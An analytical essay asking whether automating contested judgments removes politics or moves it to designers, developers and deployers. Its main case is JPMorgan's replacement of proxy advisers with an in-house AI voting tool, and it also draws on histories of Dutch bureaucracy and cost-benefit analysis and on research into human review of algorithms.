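# Does Automating a Contested Judgment Remove Its Politics or Move It?

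## Where do value choices enter an automated judgment?

An automated judgment is a decision or piece of advice that software produces in place of a person. Lenders automate decisions about loans, welfare agencies about benefits, social platforms about posts that may break their rules, and investment firms about how to vote at company meetings. Most do it for speed or cost. Some have done it while they or their advisers faced accusations of partisanship. Facebook replaced its news curators with an algorithm in 2016. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm dropped its American proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote, and turned to an AI tool, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). Whether automation removes the politics from a decision depends on what people mean by politics and on how many of the old choices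 somebody still has to make once the software is running.

### Contested judgments and the meanings of "politics"

A contested judgment is a decision on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently, not only because they lack facts. Shareholders of American companies often face one when they vote on a proposal that the company report on its lobbying. In the standard wording, quoted in ISS-Corporate's *Shareholder Resolutions in Review*, the filers want "full disclosure of a company's direct and indirect lobbying activities and expenditures" so that they can judge whether the lobbying fits the company's stated goals and its owners' interests. Boards usually object. In a passage on Election Law Blog, Yafit Cohn says they typically argue that the law already requires companies to disclose some of this and that doing it twice costs money. Two investors could agree on every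 fact, including the cost of the report, and still vote differently, because one thinks owners are entitled to know how their company uses its influence and the other would rather leave the board to run the business.

A value choice is a decision about what to aim for, what to count or which error is worse, and facts alone do not settle it. A contested judgment usually contains several value choices.

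People call a judgment political in three senses. It may involve a disagreement over values. It may favour one party, as when an analyst backs lobbying reports at companies that fund Democrats but finds reasons against them at companies that fund Republicans. Or someone may publicly accuse the people making it of such favour. Michelle Fox (2026), in *JPMorgan's Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors*, reported President Trump's accusation that proxy advisers use their power to advance "radical politically-motivated agendas". The three do not always occur together. An accuser can be wrong, and favour can go unnoticed for years. An analyst who treats every company alike still has to decide how much weight to give an owner's claim to know about lobbying.

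Favour is usually called bias. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that bias means deviation from a standard, which people who use the word often never name. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models gave no working definition of it. An investor who complains that a proxy adviser leans left may be comparing its advice with the board's view or with the average shareholder's vote, and the complaint means something different in each case.

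### How a score and a language model reach a decision

A statistical score starts from a file of past cases, each with its recorded features and the outcome the builders want to predict. A fitting procedure finds the feature weights that bring the predictions closest to the recorded outcomes. The system then applies those weights to a new case and approves it if the resulting number is above a threshold.

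A language model is a network that its developer first trains to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then adjusts until its answers resemble those that human raters prefer or that fit a written specification. To judge a case, it receives a single text containing its instructions and the documents, and generates an answer fragment by fragment, often after written reasoning. Its verdict therefore depends on both its training and that text.

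The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of software: software that applies rules people wrote by hand, software that learns to imitate people's past judgments, and software that learns to predict an outcome. A language model working from a written policy fits partly into each of the first two categories, because people wrote the rule but the model learned how to read it from other people's writing.

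### One proposal, eight points of choice

Suppose an asset manager owns shares in a company that faces the lobbying proposal, and either an analyst or a language model reads the papers and decides the vote. Both would work from the same voting guideline, a published rule saying how an investor or adviser will vote on a type of proposal. In this example, the guideline is the general rule for social and environmental proposals, including those on corporate political issues, in the *United States Proxy Voting Guidelines* of ISS, one of the two main proxy advisers. The rule is to vote case by case, looking mainly at whether the proposal is "likely to enhance or protect shareholder value". It then lists factors to consider, without giving them weights, including existing legislation, what the company already discloses, its record of fines and controversies, and whether the request is unduly burdensome.

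Value choices can enter at eight points: the decision to automate, the goal, the data and labels, the model, the written instructions, the threshold, the rule for exceptions, and the power to change any of these.

The decision to automate comes before any question of how well the machine performs. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people at all, from fairness, which concerns only how it uses that power. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that software in high-stakes settings usually replaces an office that has rules, records and ways to complain, rather than one person's free judgment. Here, too, the analyst already has a guideline and a boss, and the shareholder who filed the proposal can call and argue. A manager who hands the vote to a model either has decided that speed and uniformity are worth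 more than that call or has to pay to keep taking such calls.

The goal in the lobbying case is shareholder value over "either the short or long term", which leaves a lot open. A fund that will sell within a year and a pension fund that will hold for thirty years want different things from a lobbying report, and an investor who values disclosure for its own sake has to make the case for it in financial terms. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe the same step in hiring, where an employer wants "good" employees and someone has to choose a measurable definition of "good" because machine learning needs one.

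Critics can easily misunderstand each other about whether they object to a system's goal or to how it measures that goal. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, and so underestimated how much Black patients would gain from extra care. The common account is that cost was a poor proxy for need and that a better proxy would fix the problem. Barocas and colleagues raise the possibility that the health system actually wanted to cut costs. If so, the objection is to the goal, and better measurement would not answer it.

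Choosing data and labels means deciding what to count. The builder of a score must choose an outcome to predict, called the target variable, and label each past case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes that people roughly agree on which emails are spam but not on who is a good worker. An employer that labels punctual staff as good will mark down poorer staff if they live further from the office. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "target variable bias" for the gap between such labels and what human experts care about. A score for lobbying proposals might learn from the firm's past votes and copy any leanings its analysts had. If it learned instead from share prices after similar reports came out, it would count only what the market had priced.

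For a language model, value choices enter as early as the developer's collection of training text. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite C4, a large training corpus whose makers filtered out harmful content and, in the process, removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Selecting the documents for this one vote is also a value choice. Including the board's statement but omitting the filer's would bias both the analyst's judgment and the model's.

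The choice of model affects how vague terms are interpreted. "Unduly burdensome" has no agreed measure, so an analyst relies on experience to interpret it, and a model relies on its training. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish between the positions of a model's creators, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results, and they report that models commonly fail to follow their developers' specifications. A model might therefore interpret "burdensome" as the board does, even if nobody at the developer or the asset manager wanted that. This makes responsibility hard to assign, because the only choice a person made may have been to use the model without checking it.

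Written instructions reach a language model mainly through its system prompt, the standing text it receives before any user's request. According to *Position is Power* (2025), the developer writes the base layer, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make or advise on decisions, can only add to it; both layers take precedence over what a user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which analysed 1,309 real system prompts and surveyed 109 users, describes these prompts, which users have no part in writing, as encoding value judgments.

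Small changes in wording can affect these judgments, as a neighbouring ISS rule shows. ISS's *Americas Proxy Voting Guidelines Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025) prints the old and new text side by side. ISS used to "generally vote for" proposals seeking more disclosure of political contributions and trade association spending, but for meetings from February 2026 it decides case by case. The factors it considers barely changed. When those factors balance, the old wording favours disclosure, while the new wording leaves the decision to the reader's own leaning. An asset manager could therefore get different votes on identical facts depending on which version it put in a system prompt.

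Setting the threshold requires a judgment about which error is worse. Let *p* be the estimated chance that the lobbying report would benefit shareholders, *a* the loss from backing a useless report and *b* the loss from opposing a useful one. Backing the proposal has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*a*, and opposing it has an expected loss of *pb*, so the manager should vote for it when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If opposing a useful report is three times as bad as backing a useless one, the threshold is 0.25. If backing a useless report is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. Two managers who agree that *p* is 0.4 would therefore vote differently if one used the first threshold and the other used the second.

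In child protection, the choice of threshold also determines whether more families lose children without cause or more abuse goes undetected. Barocas and colleagues estimate that models deployed there typically have an accuracy of 0.7 to 0.8, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5, so many errors of both kinds remain. A score's threshold is a number that people can inspect, while the thresholds used by the analyst and the language model are implicit in words like "likely" and "unduly".

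A rule for exceptions determines who may depart from the automated result, and when. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, report that Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. The law no longer permitted this after the state moved the fines to a largely computerised system in 1990. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, explains that people want such discretion because policies have ambiguous and conflicting goals, and because citizens expect decisions to respond to their circumstances. But in a homelessness service that *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) examined, overrides of the official priorities peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, a pattern that need alone is unlikely to explain.

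If prosecutors charge the company's chief lobbyist a week before the meeting, an analyst who reads the news may change the vote. The model's answer changes only if the deployer has given it access to the news or arranged for a person to look at such cases. Human review may not help much, however. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) warns that a reviewer can legitimise the system's output instead of correcting it, and that officials can soften an encoded rule only by redesigning the system.

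Finally, value choices enter through the people who can change the guideline or how it is applied. ISS attributed its new rule on political contributions to client feedback and said that it "resonates with broad shareholder sentiment". The law firm Cooley, in *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025), thought ISS's changes to social and environmental rules were likely a response to complaints from industry groups and political actors. Both explanations may be right, and either way the guideline was open to pressure before any machine applied it. When an analyst applies the guideline, its author and the analyst's employer can alter the outcome. When a language model applies it, so can the model's developer, whose next version may apply the same sentence differently, and anyone at the deployer who can edit the prompt.

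### Three possible answers, and how to tell them apart

The removal claim is that automating a judgment takes the politics out of it. The relocation claim is that automation moves the politics to whoever designs, instructs or owns the system. Bovens and Zouridis make a case for each in the same article. Dutch officials handling student grants had once allotted a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for university too. Once a computer decided, the official's preferences and biases could "no longer play a role". Yet system designers now had to define the vague terms in the law, and Bovens and Zouridis call the information system "essentially political in nature". An administrative court once rejected the designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses. Automation can therefore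 end favouritism by individual officials while disagreement over values continues in the design of the system.

A middle possibility is that automation shrinks the dispute or changes its form. Barocas and colleagues note that when an institution starts using prediction, debate shifts from how to weigh each criterion to which target to predict. They cite Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, for reasons policymakers rarely spelled out. Having to name a target would have forced the authorities to state their goal, though people would still have disagreed about what it should be.

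| What to observe | If politics is removed | If it shrinks or changes form | If it is relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do accusations stop? | Yes, including from the losing side | They become rarer, or turn to something narrower, such as one rule's wording | No |
| Whom do they name? | Nobody | The author of that rule, or the same institution on new grounds | The developer, the deployer or the owner |
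| Do outcomes change? | They stop varying with anyone's leanings | They vary less from case to case, though a common tilt may remain | They follow the choices of whoever now controls the system |
| Are the choices easier to see? | Few remain to find | Easier, if someone has had to write them down | Harder, if developer or deployer keeps them private |

Accusations are the easiest of these to count but probably the least reliable. Critics may fall silent because they can no longer tell whom to blame; Barocas and colleagues warn that software spreads responsibility so widely that a decision seems to come from no one. A party that keeps losing votes also has reason to allege bias, whether or not anyone favours the other side.

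Comparing the outcomes of human and automated voting requires similar proposals. If ten analysts split five to five on near-identical lobbying proposals and a model then opposes all ten, automation has removed the inconsistency and any favour shown by a single analyst. But any bias the model has now affects votes at every company the manager holds shares in. To find the source of that bias, an investigator would keep the proposal fixed and change the model, the guideline's default and the threshold one at a time to see which change flips the vote.

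## Why would a machine take the politics out of a decision?

When the Dutch state computerised speeding fines, it ended the discretion of both prosecutors and police officers. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine, and an officer who stopped a speeding car had been able to let the driver off with a warning, depending partly on the impression the driver made. Under the new system, Bovens and Zouridis report, a camera photographs the number plate, a computer turns the record into a fine, and everyone pays the same fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit.

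The claim that automation removes politics from a decision is most convincing in cases like the speed camera. The state sets the fine for speeding before anyone knows who will drive past. Two drivers at the same speed pay the same amount, and the camera has no career, client or party to protect.

The historian Theodore Porter explains why people might accept such a rule even if an expert could do better. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he imagines a tax system in which "accountant-kings" tell each citizen what to pay. They might conceivably do better than the tax code, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of being arbitrary. In an interview with Florin in *The Greatest Number*, Porter added that welfare officials who hand out benefits according to their own sense of need may favour people whose suffering is close to them, even without ill will. People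 seen as different do especially badly under such officials.

These advantages have limits. The people who write a rule usually cannot predict which individuals will gain from it, but they can often predict which groups will. A flat fine takes a larger share of a poor driver's income than of a rich driver's, and this was predictable before any cameras were installed. Someone also has to decide which cases are alike. Under the old Dutch procedure, it could matter whether the driver had a reason to speed, had offended before or had put anyone in danger, and the fixed fine ignores all of that.

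Automated rules also don't always stay fixed. If an asset manager runs a language model on a shareholder proposal, dislikes the answer, rewords the system prompt and runs it again, the manager has chosen the vote knowing which company it concerns, much as an analyst could have.

### Favouritism and disputes over the rule

A traffic camera prevents an officer from fining one driver and letting a cousin off with a warning. But even a camera that never made a mistake would not help a driver who thinks fines should rise with income, because that driver objects to the rule itself rather than to favouritism in applying it.

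Public agencies often automate before anyone has settled what the rule should be. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, give the example of a police force that wants software to forecast crime and also wants to treat all crime equally. Equal treatment could mean concentrating officers where crime is highest, to make the most arrests, or it could mean making police as likely to intervene in a crime in a quiet area as in a busy one. Officers could carry out either policy without favouritism, but the two policies would send patrols to neighbourhoods with different residents.

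### Why the Army engineers began to calculate

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argued that officials and professions bind themselves to impersonal rules largely because outsiders distrust them. Strong professions keep their discretion. American accountants tried to keep theirs in the 1920s and 1930s, when their leaders argued that a company's figures could mislead investors without an expert's interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories to protect investors' confidence, and the accountants largely lost.

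Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of the book, reports that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom asked hard questions. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it.

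Depression-era laws also greatly increased the scale of the Corps's work, and opposition grew with it. Utility companies, which saw public dams as creeping socialism, argued that the Corps exaggerated the value of their electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railroads attacked its estimates of freight on waterways. According to Porter, these opponents won few of these disputes, but they forced the Corps to explain its sampling methods and its assumptions about interest rates at congressional hearings that had once been cosy. After that, the Corps found it very hard to defend its discretion.

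The worst fight was between two government agencies, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was to depend on the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. To avoid another fight, the government moved towards uniform methods, supervised by the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts, and agencies increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

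The two agencies were arguing about how to count benefits, not whether to compare them, as the relocation claim would predict. Still, a railroad opposed to the Corps, which once had to question the engineers' good faith, could now attack a particular freight estimate.

In Porter's view, cost-benefit analysis gave economists "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence" rather than turning them into a new ruling elite, as some of its critics believe. Others involve economists in decisions because they assume that the rules determine the answer. A firm that sells decision software can benefit from the same assumption.

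His history also weakens the inference that an institution's old judges were biased if it turns to a machine while under attack. The change is evidence that somebody powerful distrusted the judges, but it does not show bias, because they could have faced just as much pressure if they were unbiased.

A familiar method does not always settle a political dispute either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an account of flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin, where political fights have gone on for over a century. Benefit-cost analysis failed to ease the controversy there and even contributed to it. The account presents the basin as typical, but it is a single case.

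### Low bridges and student grants

The Corps's opponents at least knew there was a calculation to attack. The political theorist Langdon Winner worried about choices that people stop noticing once someone has built them into a physical object. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), he described about two hundred overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built on Long Island. According to Winner, Moses made them too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the area's parks and beaches.

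The story has not held up well. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews in a biography of Moses, one with a planner who recalled measuring an overpass with a yardstick. American parkways generally barred buses and other commercial vehicles anyway, so Moses could hardly have let them in. Black New Yorkers could also reach the Long Island beaches by many other routes, yet Jones Beach, the best known, stayed largely white.

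Joerges's version is more useful for thinking about software than Winner's. A rule kept the buses out, and people could challenge it. The bus lobby won an exception on the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon after a long and heated debate. The low bridges also show how easily an observer can infer a designer's intention from an unequal result. An investigator who finds that a model votes against most lobbying reports should read its instructions before concluding that anyone wanted that outcome.

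Winner's broader point, that a design can keep distributing advantages long after people stop discussing it, does not depend on the bridges. Dutch student grants are a better-documented example. The officials who first awarded them regarded a grant more as a favour than a right. They knew most of their students, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. Bovens and Zouridis call this a street-level bureaucracy, following the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that front-line staff in effect make policy when they decide individual cases.

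Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first stored records and printed decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law specified the assessment in detail. Staff then typed in forms, and a person considered an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. By around 2000, students were increasingly entering their own data, and the agency was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which the important employees design and connect systems and hardly anyone decides individual cases.

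Jane Sadowsky has said that AI in shareholder voting relocates judgment. In the grants agency, judgment moved to the system designers over about thirty years. They gained other powers besides defining vague terms. If the agency linked its computers to the tax authority's, for example, the two had to harmonise their income data to work efficiently. A definition written for collecting tax could then help determine who received a grant. Politicians approved the legal changes and the spending on computers, but Bovens and Zouridis found that nobody ever held an explicit debate on whether the transformation was desirable.

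In 2016, Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people in five countries, most of them public servants and contractors who built or managed predictive models. These people had similar powers. One contractor, who produced a score for the risk of knife crime among gang members, cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight. The contractor would also build the model with and without sensitive characteristics, show the police how much predictive power these added, and let the police decide what was appropriate. Whether a score may use such characteristics is a value choice, and here the contractor and the police made it together.

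How much discretion passes to designers depends on the rule they automate. Bovens and Zouridis observe that a law with an if-then structure translates easily into an algorithm, unlike one that only lists the interests to weigh. Speeding law has an if-then structure, but the ISS guideline on lobbying proposals lists factors to weigh, so software that applies it needs a designer to set the weights or a model that learns them in training. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of routine legal cases. The success of the Dutch fines is therefore weak evidence that automation would remove favouritism from a shareholder vote.

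### Blame and the human reviewer

Institutions may give up discretion to avoid blame. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) describes two ways officeholders avoid blame. In an "agency strategy", they delegate formal responsibility, and in a "policy strategy", they adopt procedures that remove discretion. Buying a decision system can do both, because an outside company built it and nobody inside the institution chose the individual result. An institution might therefore want to automate even if every decision stayed the same.

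It is less clear whether delegation shields ministers from blame. Hood and colleagues followed about 100 days of press coverage of each of two British exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, after exam bodies merged and a new computer system was introduced, about 16,700 of 147,000 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, a dispute over grade boundaries led to regrading that raised the overall grades of 1,945 candidates. Separate public bodies oversaw the exams, but in both cases ministers fully admitted the problem and their responsibility for it within two to three weeks. England's education secretary later resigned. But a missing grade is an obvious error. When people disagree about whether a decision was wrong at all, a minister or fund manager who points to the software may be able to hold out longer before accepting responsibility.

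In *The Blame Game*, Hood argues that blame can have value because it helps establish who is responsible. An institution that avoids blame by automating may also avoid having to explain its decisions.

A common safeguard is to have a person review the machine's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining it. They all depend on reviewers recognising bad outputs, and Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do so reliably.

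Reviewers make mistakes both when they accept a system's output and when they override it. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants whose risk scores recommended release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policymakers wanted human review as a check on errors, but it gave judges room for unequal treatment that the score alone would not have produced.

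The evidence is mixed. Staff who used a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. The research also predates current language models, which can give a reviewer written reasons. Those reasons might make mistakes easier to spot or easier to accept.

Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson that supports full automation for some routine work. The legal quality of decisions improved substantially when an expert system covered the whole case. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the case and officials relied on it too heavily. Partial automation may therefore be worse than either a caseworker or a complete system. It also makes the front-line operator an obvious person to blame, and Green warns that agencies and vendors can push responsibility for an algorithm's failures onto that operator.

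### When moving a dispute improves it

If automation moves a dispute from thousands of interviews to one design meeting, critics have a single rule to attack, and one victory can change every later case. When the Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the travel-expense rules, it rejected an interpretation built into the whole system. But citizens lose the official who might have listened to them, and if the meeting is private, they may never learn what to challenge. Outsiders can inspect the software only if its owner lets them, which weakens some people's argument that software is easier to inspect than a person's mind.

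Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament examine how an agency will translate a new law into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees and checklists online. They also wanted hardship clauses, so that people could raise circumstances the algorithm does not cover. These clauses restore some discretion, and Green's evidence suggests that people will not always use it well or evenly. But without them, a system can be arbitrary because it is too rigid. Green puts more weight on the decision to automate. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human review works, and to obtain democratic approval before using it.

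Openness may draw more complaints about a decision. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* contrasts Britain's closed, informal regulation with the open, quantitative and adversarial American style, and finds weaknesses in both. Britain's approach spared the public some alarm, but the essay attributes the "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including the failure to build a database of affected herds. Going by the number of complaints alone, the Army Corps would look less political in the early 1900s, when few people questioned its figures, than in 1940, when it had to defend them in public.

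## Did replacing proxy advisers with AI settle the dispute over shareholder votes?

It didn't. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped taking advice from ISS and Glass Lewis on its American votes, but federal officials continued their campaign against both firms all year and moved to change which proposals reach shareholders. Nobody seems to have publicly claimed that JPMorgan's new AI tool is politically biased, but JPMorgan has published so little about it that a critic would struggle to make the case.

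### How proxy advisers became powerful

An asset manager that runs index funds may own shares in thousands of companies, each of which holds a yearly meeting where shareholders vote on directors, executives' pay and other proposals. In 1988 the Department of Labor told pension managers in the Avon Letter that voting their shares was part of their job and that they had to do it for "the exclusive benefit of plan participants". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, adopted the same principle in a 2003 rule. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees asset managers, recounted this history in his speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* on 8 January 2026.

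The SEC never required managers to vote every share. In 2003 it wrote that a manager could skip a vote if voting cost more than the client would gain. But according to Daly, managers came to see voting on everything as safer, even when their computer-driven strategies did not require an opinion on a company's board.

Managers also had to worry about conflicts of interest, because a manager may do business with a company whose shares it votes. In two 2004 letters, since withdrawn, SEC staff indicated that managers could avoid such conflicts by handing the vote to a proxy adviser. Managers then extended the practice to votes that involved no conflict. The advisers had begun by selling research, but they came to offer everything from recommending a vote to casting it. Many managers made the adviser's recommendation their default. They could override it, though Daly remarked that overriding any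 default takes effort.

Hiring a proxy adviser was itself an attempt to keep a manager's own interests out of a contested judgment. A manager with something to gain from a vote gave the decision to an outsider with a published rulebook, and could then show clients and regulators that it had not chosen the result.

*When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (Sadowsky, 2026) gives a more sympathetic account of the advisers' origins. Jane Sadowsky, a company director and former investment banker, traces the idea to activists such as Robert Monks, who thought that scattered shareholders had no way to challenge managers and wanted to help them act together. Investors chose to follow the advisers because it was efficient and easy to defend. Over time, she argues, a method for coordinating shareholders' judgment came to replace that judgment.

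### What the critics wanted fixed

President Trump set out the case against the advisers in *Executive Order 14366* (2025), signed on 11 December. He wrote that ISS and Glass Lewis controlled more than 90 percent of their market and that their clients often followed their advice. He objected that they had supported proposals for racial equity audits and for large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and that one still gave guidance based on the race or ethnicity of board members. He argued that "investor returns should be the only priority". He also raised concerns about conflicts of interest and the quality of the advice, but gave no details of either.

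The usual complaint about conflicts of interest is that ISS tells investors how to vote at companies' meetings while its subsidiary, ISS-Corporate, sells governance advice to the same companies. Critics suspect that companies buy the advice hoping for kinder recommendations. ISS says it keeps the two businesses apart. Other critics think the advisers oppose boards too often or do poor work. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called them "incompetent", according to Torrenzano (2026) in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. Florida and Texas had already begun lawsuits and investigations before the order, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*.

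Both firms have repeatedly denied wrongdoing, Reuters reported, and some governance analysts and lawyers warned that the order could weaken shareholders' rights. Glass Lewis announced that it would stop giving all its clients the same voting advice, saying that American and European investors increasingly disagree about sustainability. In *A turning point for proxy advisors*, the law firm Winston & Strawn interprets the shift towards customised policies as recognition that one policy cannot suit every investor.

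A new tool could address some of these complaints better than others. If the advisers make careless mistakes, better software might make fewer. If the problem is ISS's consulting business, a manager can avoid it by buying advice elsewhere or producing its own. The dispute over racial equity audits is harder to resolve. ISS's general rule on social proposals looks mainly at shareholder value, so Trump and ISS can agree on that goal and still disagree about whether an audit serves it. Some investors reject the goal itself because they want companies to treat people fairly even when that brings no extra return. Anyone who writes instructions for an AI tool has to decide what the goal is and whether an audit serves it, or leave those decisions to the model.

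### What is public about Proxy IQ

JPMorgan's memo became public on 7 January, less than four weeks after the order. The bank said it no longer needed outside data or voting recommendations in the United States. It would instead use an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, to gather and analyse its own data from more than 3,000 company meetings. The tool runs on Spectrum, the bank's investment data platform. JPMorgan believes it was the first large investment firm to stop using outside advisers for American votes altogether. Wells Fargo also stopped using ISS.

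Accounts of the tool differ on who decides how to vote. Torrenzano wrote that JPMorgan would rely "solely" on the AI platform. But *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), a memo by lawyers at Wachtell Lipton, describes a tool that assists with votes and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, the people who choose a fund's investments. The memo cites the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story.

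JPMorgan's own publications support the lawyers' description. On its *Investment stewardship* page, the firm tells clients that it votes according to its "reasonable judgment" of their long-term interests. In its *Investment stewardship report*, it argues that rigorous research by experts in different functions, sectors and regions helps to deliver returns, and it presents voting as part of that work. On this view, the change brought judgment back inside the firm, because specialists who know a company now decide its vote with the help of software, whereas an outside adviser used to apply the same rules to every company.

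How far that is true depends on how closely portfolio managers review the recommendations before voting. If each of the 3,000 meetings has ten items, the firm casts 30,000 votes a year, most of them in a few spring weeks. Managers could study the contested items, but they would probably accept Proxy IQ's recommendations on the rest, and Daly's remark about defaults would then apply to JPMorgan's recommendations as much as to those of ISS. A count of how often managers overrode the tool would help settle this, but JPMorgan does not appear to have released one.

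Some of the value choices are public. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), published in April, set out separate rules for different regions and cover the firm's Proxy Committee, voting process and conflicts of interest. Outsiders can therefore read the firm's rules and learn which body inside it is responsible for voting.

Much less is known about how the software applies those rules. Reuters and ESG Today both saw the memo, but neither reported which AI model Proxy IQ uses, what instructions it receives, how it weighs competing considerations or when a person must step in. When ISS changed the default in its rule on political contributions, it published the new wording. If someone at JPMorgan made a similar change to Proxy IQ's instructions, outsiders might notice only after the votes had changed, and even then they could not be sure of the cause.

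Bringing the votes in-house also revives the conflict-of-interest problem that the SEC's 2004 letters addressed. JPMorgan Chase lends money to many large companies and advises them on mergers, and its asset management arm votes shares in many of the same companies. Previously, if someone suspected the arm of voting to please a banking client, it could point to an outsider's recommendation. Now it has to rely on its own conflict rules. Nothing suggests that the bank has misused its Proxy IQ tool, but it has more business with the companies concerned than ISS ever had.

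### Nobody to call

Sadowsky makes the best-known argument that such a tool only moves the judgment, in this case to the design of the model, the data used to train it, the weight given to each variable and the rules for overriding the result. She thinks these choices matter as much as a proxy adviser's voting policy and are harder to see.

She illustrates the danger with an imaginary company. Its chair shares a name with an executive involved in a scandal at another firm, and an AI system confuses the two. The board has delayed replacing the chief executive for a year to keep the company stable during an acquisition, but it has explained this only in scattered filings and conversations, so the system marks the delay as a weakness. A few days before the meeting, a blogger publishes baseless criticism of the board, and the system takes that in too. The directors learn that something went wrong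 only when they see the vote, and they may have had no analyst to call and no clear way to correct the record in time.

Two of these three failures are factual errors. A human analyst could also confuse two people with the same name or believe a bad blog post, and software might do so less often. The memo mentions only JPMorgan's own data, so it is unclear whether Proxy IQ reads blogs. The delayed succession is closer to a contested judgment, since investors could know the board's reasons and still disagree about whether a year was too long. There the company wants a chance to argue its case rather than correct a mistake.

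JPMorgan still has staff who meet with companies, and it publishes statistics on those meetings. Sadowsky accepts that humans design and supervise these systems and sometimes override them. She advises boards to ask investors what triggers a human review, how they handle factual disputes and how quickly they can correct an error. If JPMorgan answers such questions well, a company may be better off than it was under ISS, because it can speak directly to the investor casting the votes. A small shareholder group that has filed a proposal needs the same access but is less likely to get it. Sadowsky writes for company directors and does not discuss such groups.

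Her argument also leaves out a benefit of moving the judgment. A mistake or slant at ISS could affect the votes of many clients at once, while one in Proxy IQ affects only the shares that JPMorgan votes. A lawyer's post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, "Proxy IQ"* (2026), describes a "fragmentation era" for investor votes and raises the concern that the extra flexibility will mean extra work for companies. For anyone whose main complaint was that two firms had too much power, fragmentation is an improvement even if every new tool has values built into it. But the improvement could be temporary. If many managers build their tools on the same few language models, a slant in one model could again affect votes across the market, this time without a published guideline behind it. Tests of how AI models vote on shareholder proposals bear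 directly on that risk.

### Who answers for the vote

Daly gave his speech the day after the news about JPMorgan. Speaking for himself rather than for the SEC, he complained that a small group of advisers was imposing "external political and social ideologies" on public companies. He then recommended AI, asking his audience to imagine an agent that could read hundreds of company documents, "assess them against your expressed values" and produce voting recommendations almost for free. He said people would have to train such agents and review their output, and he wanted AI to enhance human judgment without replacing it.

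Daly did not claim that AI would remove values from the vote. An asset manager would have to state its values before the agent could apply them. He objected that the wrong people had been choosing the values, and he liked AI because it gave managers a cheap way to choose for themselves. People usually criticise automation when they say it moves a judgment, but Daly wanted to move it. His proposal still leaves open how a manager with millions of clients should decide whose values to express. It is also cheap only if the review is light, since reading hundreds of recommendations properly takes almost as much skilled labour as writing them.

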